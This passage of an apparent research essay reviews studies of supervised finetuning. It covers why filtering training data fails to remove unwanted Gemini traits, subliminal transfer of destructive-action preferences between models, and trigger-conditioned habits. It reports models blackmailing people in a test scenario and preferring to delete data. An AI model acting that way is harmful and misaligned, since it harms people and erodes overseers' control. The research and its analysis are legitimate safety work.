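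The result is even weaker evidence about what comparisons could teach. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists instruction examples, human preferences and reinforcement learning data among the data used after pretraining for that closely related model. If the later stages changed little, that may be because the preference data contained few pairs that differed in safety. One reader of the update suggested that Google's safety training in those stages might be weak.

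Google DeepMind does not say in the update who wrote Gemini's SFT responses. A companion post mentions filtering the responses of an "SFT teacher model", so a model must have written at least some of them, but Google DeepMind does not give the share. As with *Value Drifts*, the finding is good evidence that imitation can shape how a model behaves, but it is not evidence that human experts conveyed their judgment through demonstrations.

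### Traits that nobody chose

If SFT shapes conduct so strongly, an obvious way to remove a bad habit is to delete the demonstrations that show it. In the companion post, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Google DeepMind reports that this often works surprisingly poorly. The researchers studied three unwanted traits of Gemini:

- **Date confusion.** The model doubts that the year is really 2026.
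- **Blackmail.** The model blackmails someone in a highly artificial test scenario.
- **Negative emotion.** The model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

To find the source of these traits, they took 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model that did not show them. They trained copies of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on these prompts, with responses from different teacher models. The copy trained on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro still blackmailed people and doubted the date. Both traits largely disappeared in the copy trained on the original responses in Olmo's data, which came from two other models. Negative emotion fell whichever teacher they used, so its source was probably something in Gemini's own SFT prompts or in the responses to them.

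The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses to those prompts with Olmo's removed the date confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. They got the same result for blackmail with the 540 prompts where either model's response involved role-play. They think that Gemini blackmails people largely because it tends to role-play and that this tendency carries over to the test.

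Deleting examples leaves a model without guidance on such prompts, so it may generalize from the remaining examples. Replacing them shows the model what to do instead. Movva and colleagues likewise improved their reward model by reversing bad choices, although they did not report whether deleting those choices would have worked equally well.

Google DeepMind set out seven hypotheses for why filtering fails. Two seem to fit the results best:

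- **Milder examples.** The filter catches clear cases of a trait but misses faint ones, and the model generalizes from those.
- **An inferred character.** The model works out what kind of assistant would have written all the responses, and adopts that assistant's other habits too.

The researchers could not decide between the two explanations. Date confusion rose smoothly as they mixed in more of Gemini's responses at random, which they regard as mild evidence for the second. But the three traits behaved differently, so the model had not learned to be like Gemini in every way.

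Changing the teacher affected blackmail and date confusion, which counts against the hypotheses that pretraining fixed the trait or that the prompts alone caused it. Another possibility is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a teacher's traits from unrelated data. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which traits passed between models through sequences of numbers, but only when both models had started from the same base model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not, so Google DeepMind considers this explanation unlikely. The paper also cites later work in which a teacher's sentiments passed to models from other families, even after researchers had paraphrased the whole data set.

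In another experiment, reported in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), researchers trained a teacher model to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting data, then trained students on its work after removing the destructive examples. A language model added as a second filter found only one more example to remove among 1,200. The students still acquired the preference. Measured transfer averaged 41.8 percent with the second filter and 35.5 percent without it, but results varied so much between training runs that the difference is probably noise.

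The same researchers also trained a teacher to be destructive only after a trigger phrase. Its students did not inherit this conditional habit at all. Professional norms that depend on the situation might also fail to transfer, but the researchers note that this teacher had seen fewer destructive examples, so its habit may just have been weaker.

These experiments have mixed implications for experts' demonstrations. If a model can infer a character from thousands of responses, it might learn norms that no single response makes obvious, and the case for demonstrations depends on this. But it could also learn the experts' faults. If doctors at one hospital tend to play down patients' pain, deleting the worst notes might leave many milder examples, and nobody would think to look for those unless they had already noticed the habit. The teachers in these experiments were all language models, though,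 so we don't know from them whether human experts' habits are equally hard to filter out.

### Teaching a trait on purpose

Google DeepMind also used demonstrations in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*. The researchers wrote a list of traits and had Gemini 3.1 Pro invent situations where each one mattered. The model then responded to these situations with the relevant part of the list in its prompt, and revised its responses to show the trait more naturally. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on the revised responses without including the list.

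The training examples were single replies to people asking for difficult advice. The model still improved somewhat on all four safety tests, which included tasks where it could act by using software and long conversations with a simulated patient who had delusions. SFT had therefore taught something more general than how to answer the training prompts. But the traits began as written rules, so the demonstrations conveyed standards someone had already written down.

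The researchers also compared SFT with preference optimization. For each prompt, they generated a second response without the list of traits and used it as the rejected one. Ordinary DPO mainly made the rejected responses extremely unlikely rather than making the preferred ones more likely. A modified version that limits this effect sometimes did slightly better than SFT, but it was harder to keep stable, and they decided it was not worth using. As in DITTO, the preferred responses were themselves demonstrations, so this comparison does not show how well the model would have learned from choices between its own responses.

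The demonstrations caused trouble when they were too similar. In an early attempt to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, every example looked reasonable on its own. After training, the model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" The researchers' explanation is that if nearly all the data have the form "if X, then do Y", a model can fit them by learning "always do Y".

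They began using a language model to search whole batches of examples for repeated patterns. Many examples opened with sympathy for the user's feelings, and removing them reduced such openings from 26 to 20 percent of the trained model's responses. Many also began with a direct verdict on what the user had said, and removing those reduced such openings from 52 to 41 percent. Neither change noticeably affected how often the trained model endorsed a patient's delusions, so a test of that behavior alone would not have revealed either pattern. Because the new examples left out many kinds of request, mixing in ordinary SFT data also helped to prevent odd behavior.

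Handover notes could teach a similar "always" rule if the doctors who wrote them chose only patients who needed a warning. To prevent this, the doctors would also have to supply notes for patients who needed no warning, including some who might at first seem to need one.
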